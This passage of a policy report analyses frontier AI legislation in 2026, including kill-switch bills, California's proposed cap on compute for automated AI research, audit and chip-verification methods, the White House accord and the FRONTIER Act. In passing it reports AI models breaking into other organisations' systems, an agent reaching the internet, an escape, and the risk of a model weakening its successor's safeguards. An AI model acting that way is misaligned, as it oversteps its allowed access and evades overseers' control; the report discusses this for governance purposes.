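Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, is the bill's most prominent critic. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says it is "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyberattack. The July timeline supports his claim, but it applies to the government's order and much less to the duty to keep a working switch, which would let the company act faster.

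He also expects companies to aim for the legal minimum, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety" and stop them from competing to be safer. Any minimum standard carries this risk, but it is smaller here than for most rules because a company gains little by being barely able to shut down its own model.

Thierer's third objection is foreign competition. American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, and he blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's weakness in commercial drones. The comparison isn't close, because drone operators needed permission before they could fly, while H.R. 9917 would let a company release any model without approval. The company would have to do some engineering work and would risk receiving a mistaken order. Thierer is right, though, that the bill gives little protection against a dangerous model run from abroad.

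Thierer's worry about abuse is the most serious. In 2010 lawmakers proposed an "internet kill switch" for national emergencies, then abandoned it partly because of fears for free speech. After the June order, Thierer expressed concern for "politically unfavored actors" in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), and said that the administration's priority seemed to be taking down Anthropic.

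Lieu replies that the government needs "clear authority and process". Just Security's analysis lends him some support, since it suggests that without a safety law Commerce may have only secret, one-off directives to use. H.R. 9917 would at least require defined grounds, a report to Congress and a route to court, but it would not stop Commerce from sending another export letter. Only Anthropic's draft would block the use of other agencies' powers, and a good emergency law would include that clause.

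### Constitutional challenges

A company that received an order would probably go to court, and it would have at least three arguments.

The first is due process, the rule that government may not take away property without fair procedure. A developer could object that it lost its main product before it had a hearing. American courts have long allowed the government to act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a mine immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public. That law gave officials five days to answer a request for relief, the same period as H.R. 9917. The bill looks weaker where it allows an order after a past incident without requiring a continuing danger. It also gives users no way to appeal, even though DHS could order a company to suspend a particular user's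 account.

That power to suspend accounts adds to the free-speech problem. The bill lists breaking a model's terms of service as one ground for suspending a user, and those terms may forbid legal speech. DHS would need a covered incident first, and the sponsors could remove the remaining concern by limiting suspensions to accounts connected with that incident.

EFF, a digital rights group, argues more broadly that limits on access to AI models are especially suspect when the government imposes them without clear and fair standards. It says the June order failed that test because other models with similar hacking capabilities stayed on sale. The argument draws on EFF's challenge to export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, when, it says, courts recognised that code is a form of speech.

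The government's best reply is that it is stopping what a system does, and would do so whatever ideas the system expressed. This is convincing for an agent that is breaking into a bank's computers, but much less so for a chatbot that only answers questions, even dangerous ones. EFF itself accepts that serious cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules, as long as the rules are rational and even-handed.

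California faces a further challenge because its order would affect people in other states, and the Constitution limits how far a state can burden interstate commerce. The US Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to bring such challenges against state AI laws, and Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws that could be affected. AI policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, considers the development of frontier models "clearly interstate commerce" and a matter for federal law.

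California can cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let it ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. It can add that several leading developers have their headquarters in California. But the pork law set conditions for sales within the state. An order to switch off servers in Texas, which would also shut down a service used in Ohio, goes further. California could limit its order to users in the state, which would be easier to defend in court but would do almost nothing to stop an agent attacking computers over the internet.

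## California's proposed limit on AI systems doing AI research

California's November 2026 recommendations would let the state limit the share of a company's compute that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The limit would give the state some control over how fast developers build their next model, which a shutdown order can't do because it only stops models that already exist.

The Governor of California presents this as a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. But the cap would apply to compute used for automated research, so it could take effect well before people stopped being involved in building new systems.

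### Why AI research is singled out

Most of the rules in earlier sections are based on the assumption that models will keep improving at roughly the present speed. Illinois will require annual audits, and New York will require developers to report on their internal use of models every quarter. Wiblin thinks that once AI systems do essentially all the work of developing their successors, progress might become 2, 5, 10 or even 20 times as fast. At ten times today's speed, a quarterly report would cover as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

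The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) that if automation speeds up AI research, dangers could arrive sooner and humans could have less oversight of the work.

The first risk matters most where defence is slow. Software companies can use a new model to find and patch flaws before attackers get access to it, but nobody can protect a population from an engineered virus as quickly. Less oversight could leave a company's monitoring further behind its models, and a model in charge of training its successor could weaken the safeguards people had planned for that successor. Fist and colleagues also worry that a company whose private models are far ahead of anything on sale could gain unusual economic or political power. They accept that these risks are hard to evaluate with existing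 evidence.

### How much research AI systems do now

There is fairly good evidence that AI systems are taking on more research, though most of it comes from AI companies. Fist and colleagues cite Anthropic findings, covering eight months, that suggest its models have quickly become good at open-ended tasks its technical staff work on. These tasks require the model to come up with several approaches and choose between them. Fist and colleagues consider the evidence on this kind of judgement less clear than the evidence on programming.

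Two Anthropic experiments they cite offer similar evidence. In one, models sped up AI training significantly more than people did in the same amount of time. In the other, models spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers managed 23 per cent in a similar time. Two people are a very small comparison group, and Anthropic ran both experiments itself.

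It is much less clear that this has made AI progress faster. As of August, Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while independent measurements by Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent speed-up. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe newer and more alarming evidence, including a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work and similar but milder findings that OpenAI published in November. Outsiders can't easily check such findings, because the companies hold the records.

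Automating research may not speed it up much. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive from past trends that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete must grow in proportion to compute. If so, better software alone could not cause explosive progress. But they assume this in their model, so the model is weak evidence for it.

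Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research differ. Fist and colleagues report that a simple model by METR projects AI doing more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have pointed to full automation by 2028, and Wiblin says it might begin next summer. The possible speed-up is therefore a good reason to start measuring now, but a weaker reason to choose any particular date for a cap.

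### Reports now and a cap in reserve

California's plan largely follows that order. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the licensed outside evaluators would check the reports. The state could cap the share of compute used for automated research once that research created a material risk of catastrophe.

Quarterly reports would be useful even if California never used the cap. Officials could see whether the share was rising at every company or only at one, and compare it with how fast the models were improving. They would also have the baseline they need to tell how much a cap of 15 per cent would reduce the share, if at all.

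The trigger is harder to design because a "material risk of catastrophe" is a judgement, and officials may reach it late if progress speeds up between two reports. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested one possible measure, the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a rapid fall would suggest rapid progress. A state could use such a measure as an early warning, but it would need to verify the figures, because a company has an interest in making them look unremarkable.

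The grassroots campaign AI Special Session wants legislators to impose a cap immediately. Its appeal, *Newsom: Call a Special Session on AI Safety*, quotes the state's report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign replies that technology moves faster than government, and that it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. This is a good argument against leaving the decision entirely to officials' judgement, but it gives no basis for choosing where to set the cap. A number chosen before the first reports would be mostly a guess.

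In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are more cautious than California about restricting automated AI research. They would first identify which kinds are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to safer work, such as serving more customers, building new applications, or making further automation safer. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing research outweigh the drawbacks. They also oppose legally requiring companies to publish their progress in automating research, and would limit compulsory public disclosure to how companies manage the risks.

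Their approach should slow useful work less than a cap on all automated research. An AI system that tests a new defence against hackers might be exempt, while one that redesigns how the next model is trained would not. But someone has to sort every project into the right group, and companies know far more about their projects than officials do. California's plan requires only one distinction, though that one is also difficult to make.

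State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, has proposed a "pacing" bill that CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* calls the first of its kind. The article does not give the bill's terms, and it is unclear whether this is the Frontier AI Safety Act that Becker had announced in October. That act would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount and have it independently verified, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

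A developer could meet a minimum for safety research and still double its automated research by taking chips away from customers, so the minimum would not limit automated research as a cap would. But it would give the developer a reason to fund safety work, which usually earns less than a better model.

The cap may be dropped during drafting. Wiblin notes that when Governor-elect Becerra welcomed the report, he listed standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but not the cap. Timing is also a problem for anyone who expects rapid progress in 2027, because a law passed that year would by default take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect when signed but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority, but by Wiblin's account it takes effect about three months after the session ends.

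### What a cap of 15 per cent would do

Suppose a company has 100,000 identical chips and uses 30,000 of them, or 30 per cent, for automated AI research. If California then capped that share at 15 per cent, the company would comply by moving 15,000 chips to other work.

It could also keep all 30,000 chips where they are and relabel half of the jobs:

- Agents that write training code could go down as ordinary software engineering, along with agents that repair the billing system.
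- Experiments on making a model follow instructions could count as safety research, even though they also make it more useful.
- A member of staff could approve each experiment with a click, so that the research appeared to be led by a person.
- Research agents could reach the model through the service that customers use, so that their work looked like sales.

The company's report would show 15 per cent in each case, and its research would continue as before.

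The law therefore has to define AI research carefully. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a coding agent would count as doing AI research if it improved the software that trains a model, or if it ran experiments and picked the best results. A definition that included both might cover much of the programming at an AI company, but excluding both would exempt much of the work the cap is meant to limit.

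A company might not need to mislabel anything to get around the limit. If it bought another 100,000 chips, 15 per cent of the new total would be 30,000, as many as it used for research before. Chips also differ in speed. If a company with 100,000 chips reserved its newest 15,000 for research, and those were three times as fast as the rest, it would be using 15 per cent of its chips but about 35 per cent of its computing power (45,000 ÷ 130,000). The law should count operations rather than chips, and might need to cap the total used for research as well as the share.

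Even if developers comply with the cap and halve the number of chips they use for research, their research output eventually recovers. Suppose research output is the number of chips multiplied by the output per chip, and better models and methods multiply output per chip by *g* every year. Output halves when the cap starts and returns to its old level after *t* years, when *g*^*t* = 2, so *t* = ln 2 ÷ ln *g*.

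| Growth in each chip's research output | Time until output regains its old level | Cap needed after one year to keep output at half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 7.6 months | 5 per cent |
| 6 times a year | 4.6 months | 2.5 per cent |

Under a fixed cap, the company still does only half the research it would have done without one. But it stays about 7.6 or 4.6 months behind where it would have been, instead of falling further behind.

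The calculation assumes that automated research is the only source of progress, that the company's total compute stays the same, that half the chips do half the research, and that the cap does not affect how fast each chip becomes more productive. If total compute doubled every year, output would grow sixfold a year instead of threefold, and the delay would shrink to 4.6 months. The last assumption probably understates the cap's effect, because the research it restricts helps make chips more productive. If each chip's productivity growth slowed from 3 times a year to 1.7 times, output would take about 16 months to recover.

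*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a larger cut, which would gain more time. All research into making models more capable, whether done by people or AI systems, would be capped at 15 per cent of a company's compute. This would remove any advantage in pretending that a person had led an experiment, but it would also restrict human researchers. In the paper's example, such research uses 64 per cent of a company's compute before the cap. By the formula above, cutting that to 15 per cent would gain between 10 and 16 months. Larsen and Dean's rough estimate is a year if the cap starts in January 2027.

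They don't think a year would be enough to prevent a disaster, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable. The value of any cap depends heavily on how people use the time it provides. A seven-month delay could let a developer repair its monitoring or a legislature finish a law, but if everyone carried on as usual, the same dangers would arrive seven months later.

### How anyone could check

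Enforcing a cap requires knowing how many chips a company uses and what it uses them for. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI research short of switching off the chips depends on this information. Without it, a company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. The same applies to rules that don't mention compute, such as a ban on using a new model for research until it has been on sale for some months.

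Data-centre records are the most practical method in 2026. The full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of all its computing work, measured in chip-hours. An entry could include the type of job, who ran it, and which chips, model and data it used. The auditor would check the entries, adjust for differences in chip speed, and separate research that improves capabilities from the rest.

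They concede that the basic version would not withstand a company with a strong reason to cheat. With further checks, they think an auditor could limit the error to about 6 per cent, though the system has never been used to enforce a real cap. If that figure means 6 percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15 per cent could be using 21. Auditors would also have trouble when customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their requests, because a company could hide its own research among them.

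If a company leaves a data centre out of its records, an auditor can't find it from the records alone. The auditor could compare them with chip purchases and electricity bills, which are harder to fake. Electricity use shows that chips are busy, but not whether the company is using them to serve customers or run experiments.

Chip location checks would help find missing chips. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a round trip of five thousandths of a second or less means the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Software can do this on some existing chips, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced an optional version in late 2025. The check is more useful against smuggling than relabelling, because a chip in the right building could still be used for work that isn't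 allowed.

Controls built into chips are the least mature. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed for training. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the researchers, writes in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the chips could also block any model that had not passed an approval process. The group has in mind a pause of about ten years.

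It would be difficult to get around such chips by relabelling work, but manufacturers would have to produce them first, and the training chips already in data centres would keep working. Inference-only chips also fit California's cap badly, because they would still let an AI agent plan experiments and write code, which only requires running an existing model. They would block only the agent's training runs.

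Fist and colleagues want the US government and industry to build facilities for testing verification hardware, offer prizes for better methods and construct a fully verifiable data centre. Their proposals suggest that technology rival countries could rely on without trusting each other is still far from ready. California needs less, because it can combine company records with whistleblowers, on-site evaluators and fines for false reports, none of which requires a new chip.

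### Would a cap hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to slowing American AI is that China would overtake the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson raised it in September when he rejected calls for an emergency session on AI rules, saying, "We will lose the race to China" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, 2026).

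The objection has some force. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind. The halving in the example above would delay an American company by 4.6 to 7.6 months, enough to erase most or all of that lead if Chinese companies kept up their present speed.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would take away a good part of the United States' lead over China, but probably not all of it. Chinese developers train models on American models' answers and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and spies may steal other methods. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without such help. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy.

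Delaying the release of new models might even preserve the lead, because Chinese companies would have to wait for them too. But a release delay doesn't slow research inside American companies, so it does little to limit automated research and widens the gap between private and public models.

Parrack (2026) says in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If a cap moved chips out of research, they would still serve customers, and a government could let companies move them back if China came close to catching up.

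One weakness in this argument is that China might pool its chips while American companies compete with each other. If four American companies split the country's compute equally, each would have 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project. If both sides devoted the same fraction of their compute to research and a cap then halved the American fraction, each company would have about 1.1 times as much research compute as the Chinese project.

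The nine-to-one ratio also depends on export controls, which are leaky. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for tighter rules and allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China. Supporters of a cap therefore have good reason to want stricter chip controls too. An agreement with China would be even better. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such an agreement.

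### Less careful companies

American companies have the same worry about each other. Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that none of them wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. To get around this, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois safety laws asked the leading companies in September to agree to pace development, with independent verification (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). The agreement would be voluntary, so the least careful company could stay out.

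Wiblin thinks developers could not move all their researchers out of California within months to avoid a legal cap, and that the law could reach companies elsewhere that do business in the state, subject to the legal challenges described in the last section. But a well-funded newcomer with no sales in California might still escape the cap, and a company could keep its researchers in San Francisco while running their experiments in another state, where California's inspectors would have less power. The duty to report would therefore have to cover all of a company's compute, wherever it was.

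A cap on the share of compute would also treat large and small companies differently. Under a 15 per cent cap, a leading developer with a million chips could use 150,000 for automated research, while a rival with 100,000 chips could use only 15,000. The rival could no longer catch up by putting most of its chips into research. The cap would restrain careful newcomers as much as reckless ones and help today's leaders keep their position. Exempting companies below a certain amount of compute would reduce the problem, provided the exemption ended before a company could train a frontier model.

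## The White House Accord and the rival bills in Congress

A federal law could avoid several problems with California's plans, because Congress can regulate a company in every state at once. By late November 2026, members of Congress had put forward several bipartisan proposals on frontier AI safety, but none had become law, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The Trump administration has instead relied mostly on voluntary commitments, mainly an accord that President Trump signed with six companies on 29 September.

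### What the companies signed

Trump published the accord as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term his administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reported that the document itself is titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

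It fills only two pages, including a page of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises four things:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release, and that stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
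- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law later.

The first promise mentions monitoring during training and deployment but not during testing. The part about hacking isn't limited to those stages, so it probably applies to a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. According to the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, an outside auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a weak control that works as designed would pass. The company chooses the auditor, and none of the four promises requires it to publish the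 findings or send them to the government. Amodei's and Altman's pledges to admit embedded evaluators go further.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it and no procedure for deciding whether a company has kept its word. Trump called it "morally binding", and the Associated Press reported that he would name someone to oversee it. A signatory could still get into legal trouble indirectly. If it falsely claimed to have an outside auditor, a state attorney general could sue it for misleading the public, which is part of California's case against OpenAI. If it wrote the four promises into its safety framework, SB 53 would require it to follow them.

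The accord is public, but the White House's rulebook for frontier models is not, so outsiders can't judge whether a company is following it. In August the White House called in the leading AI companies to clear up confusion about how it would regulate these models, but it kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

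### The case for self-regulation

The accord's first sentence states its basic idea, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Supporters give four main reasons for this approach.

Companies know their own systems best and can act quickly. OpenAI extended its monitoring and rebuilt its test environments within weeks of the July breach. California took four months to produce recommendations, which still need a law to take effect.

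Rules also go out of date. Andrew Freedman (2026), who runs the nonprofit Fathom, says the technology is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He uses this to argue for the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would have the government license competing private evaluators and let it revoke their licences. His point is a much stronger argument against putting detailed tests in a statute than against having a regulator.

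Another worry is that the industry could capture its regulator. A regulator needs the industry's expertise and its staff may hope to work there, so it may end up writing rules that suit the largest companies. A voluntary standard, by contrast, can't legally keep a newcomer out of the market. But self-regulation also carries the risk of capture, because an auditor that a company picks and pays has even more reason to please that company than a regulator does.

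The last reason is that a legal minimum can displace better practice. A company that does more than the law requires bears an extra cost and may get nothing for it, so its lawyers advise doing only what the law requires. Without a minimum, the argument goes, companies compete for trust. Mark Zuckerberg made a version of this claim when he said the accord's controls and audits should give people more confidence in each company's technology (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Competition for trust works best where customers can see the difference, as they can with a car's crash rating. Few customers can tell whether a developer monitors its training runs, and the people at risk from a cyberattack may not be customers.

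In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### How voluntary promises have held up

The accord has a precedent in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which President Biden announced in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made those commitments, but Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the 2026 accord. The Biden administration described the 2023 commitments as a first step and promised to pursue bipartisan legislation. More than three years later there is still no such law, and research on earlier commitments has found that companies kept them unevenly.

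In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is good evidence that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it might be expensive. It also supports the claim that competition penalises caution, for which there was little other evidence. It doesn't show that Anthropic became careless. The company changed its policy openly, which was arguably better than leaving in place a promise it no longer meant to keep.

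Later that year Anthropic paused some of its work, though no law required it to. After finding that its models had broken into other organisations, it halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to a post it published in August. OpenAI's two-week pause in August was also voluntary. After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

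These pauses show that companies will sometimes accept a costly delay, and that they can stop work faster than a government could make them. But the pauses came after models had already broken into other people's systems, and each company decided what to pause and when it was safe to resume. Although nobody ordered them to stop, both were under heavy public pressure and knew that legislators were drafting new rules. It is hard to say whether either would have paused over a danger that only its own staff knew about.

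Anthropic gave up a promise to pause and then paused anyway, so a written pledge may be a poor guide to what a company will do. A government that relies on pledges is depending on the company to judge well when the decision arises.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed binding proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June, which they later split into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

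The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same compute threshold as California, 10^26 operations, and sorts developers into three tiers:

- Any frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, have an outside auditor check its compliance every year, and register with the government. These duties apply to a company with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the past three years.
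- A very large developer must also hire a licensed evaluator for ongoing assessment. For this tier, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

California's revenue threshold is $500 million in a single year, so the FRONTIER Act would cover a well-funded newcomer much sooner. The Act would still not cover a company with almost no sales. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is a mistake because dangerous models will need less compute as training becomes more efficient.

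The bill defines a reportable incident much better than SB 53 does. Theft of a model's weights counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does loss of control. A developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Under this rule, OpenAI might have had to report in late May, when staff noticed that an agent had reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that the May episode was too minor to count.

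The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which addresses vague promises. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms. A federal regulator with this power could demand more, which California can't easily do.

The licensed evaluators would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would also examine models the developer uses only internally. They would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard would allow risks that very few people would accept from a nuclear power station. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits a year and has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a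 $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion a year, less than the benefits, so the model would pass.

The bill also leaves unclear what happens after a bad report. The developer must describe what it has done or plans to do about the evaluator's recommendations, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill fines a developer for failing to respond, but it does not clearly fine one that responds and does too little. Bullock criticised the June draft for a similar gap. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

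In cases of imminent danger, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. This power is better designed than the one in H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, because the secretary could use it before an incident happened and apply it to models that aren't sold.

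Fines can reach $1 million a day for each violation, or $10 million for defying an emergency order, and wilful defiance is a crime. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and sue for most of the fines themselves, which is a useful safeguard if the federal government loses interest in enforcement.

The bill would protect evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Without that protection, few firms might take on the work. But developers would choose and pay their evaluators, and the protection would give evaluators one less reason to be strict. Keeping them strict would therefore depend heavily on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences.

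### Anthropic's draft, and who writes the rules

Baker Botts traces Anthropic's draft bill to a framework that the company published in June, and the coverage figures below come from that framework.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | For most duties, over $50 million of revenue *and* at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | Over $500 million a year from AI *or* over $1 billion a year of AI research spending |
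| Outside evaluators | Licensed by Commerce, for the largest developers | Registered with Commerce, for all covered developers |
| Reporting | Developers report incidents within 72 hours, and evaluators refer imminent catastrophic risks within 72 hours | Developers report major incidents to Commerce, and evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
| Stopping a model | Order by the Secretary of Commerce, then a hearing and court review | Order by a federal judge |
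| State law | Bars new state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides some state laws on the same subjects |

Anthropic's draft is better in one respect because its thresholds are joined by "or", so it would cover a company that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing. Such a company would escape most of the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft also protects whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act has no section on them, although Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, H.R. 3460, which has been in committee since May 2025.

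Anthropic has an interest in the rules it drafts. It would prefer that judges enforce them rather than officials, having lost the use of two models for 19 days under a Commerce Department order. Rules that cost every company the same amount are easier for a leading company like Anthropic to afford than for a smaller rival. A single federal law would also spare it from further California rules. OpenAI is in a similar position. It published its own blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

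The proposals may still be right, since developers know where the practical difficulties are and some of these clauses would bind the developers themselves. But legislators should ask whom each clause helps, and be most suspicious of those that limit what the government can do. Two of the companies that signed the accord have also asked for binding rules, which suggests they don't think the accord is enough.

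### A licence before release

Neither proposal would make a developer get permission before it releases a model. The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but this is a registration that only has to give details such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The bill gives officials no power to refuse the statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

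The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes further. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. They would not have to pass the tests, so this is not quite a licensing requirement.

Bullock reports that even senior Trump administration officials considered a licensing system like the one for new medicines, and describes the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 as licensing in practice. If so, it had no published standard or application form. Without a law to use, an administration that dislikes regulation can still end up regulating strictly and arbitrarily.

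A proper licence would require the developer to prove that a model is safe enough before it can do harm. Officials would have to confirm this, but current tests can't establish it for rare failures. They would probably either approve nearly everything or delay products for months on weak evidence. For now, it is better to require an evaluator's report before release and let the government block a model only if the evaluator finds a serious danger, which is easier to establish than safety.

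### Preemption as a floor or a ceiling

A federal law can displace state law either by setting a floor, which applies in every state but lets states demand more, or by setting a ceiling, which bars states from adding any requirements.

Congress has tried to preempt state AI laws before, offering little in exchange. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that a later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. ArcaMax reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption.

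The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the clause is aimed at laws already in force, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, according to the summary from Trahan's office.

Replacing SB 53 as it stands with a federal law might be a good trade for California, because the federal law probably would have required a report on the Hugging Face breach, which SB 53 did not. Bullock calls this kind of exchange, in which each federal rule replaces its state equivalent, a very reasonable compromise.

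A ceiling would rule out measures California wants to adopt next, including compulsory evaluators under state licence and a 48-hour reporting deadline. The clause does not mention shutdown orders or limits on automated research, so a court might let those stand. But California's cap on automated research depends on quarterly reports of how companies use their compute, and a company could argue that those reports are a new disclosure duty. The state might then have no way to enforce the cap.

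On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version, which would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law and displace weaker ones, Broadband Breakfast reported. No bill text had appeared a week later. The federal 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15-day one, but the state's proposed 48-hour deadline would remain, as would its licensed evaluators. Courts would sometimes struggle to decide which law protects the public more, for example when a state sets a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would settle most of these cases.

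Supporters of a ceiling want to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would create a uniform national standard. State laws differ little at present because New York and Illinois copied most of theirs from California, but they would diverge if each state licensed its own evaluators and wrote its own tests. A floor could reduce the burden by requiring states to accept a federal evaluator's work and ask only for what that work left out.

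The bigger danger of a ceiling is that the states could not fill the gap if the federal regulator did nothing, or if its rules were late or weak. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who writes the rules, and Bullock notes that the present secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. A floor is therefore safer. If Congress insists on a ceiling, it should at least make it expire after a few years, as the June draft would have done.

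### The votes to pass a law

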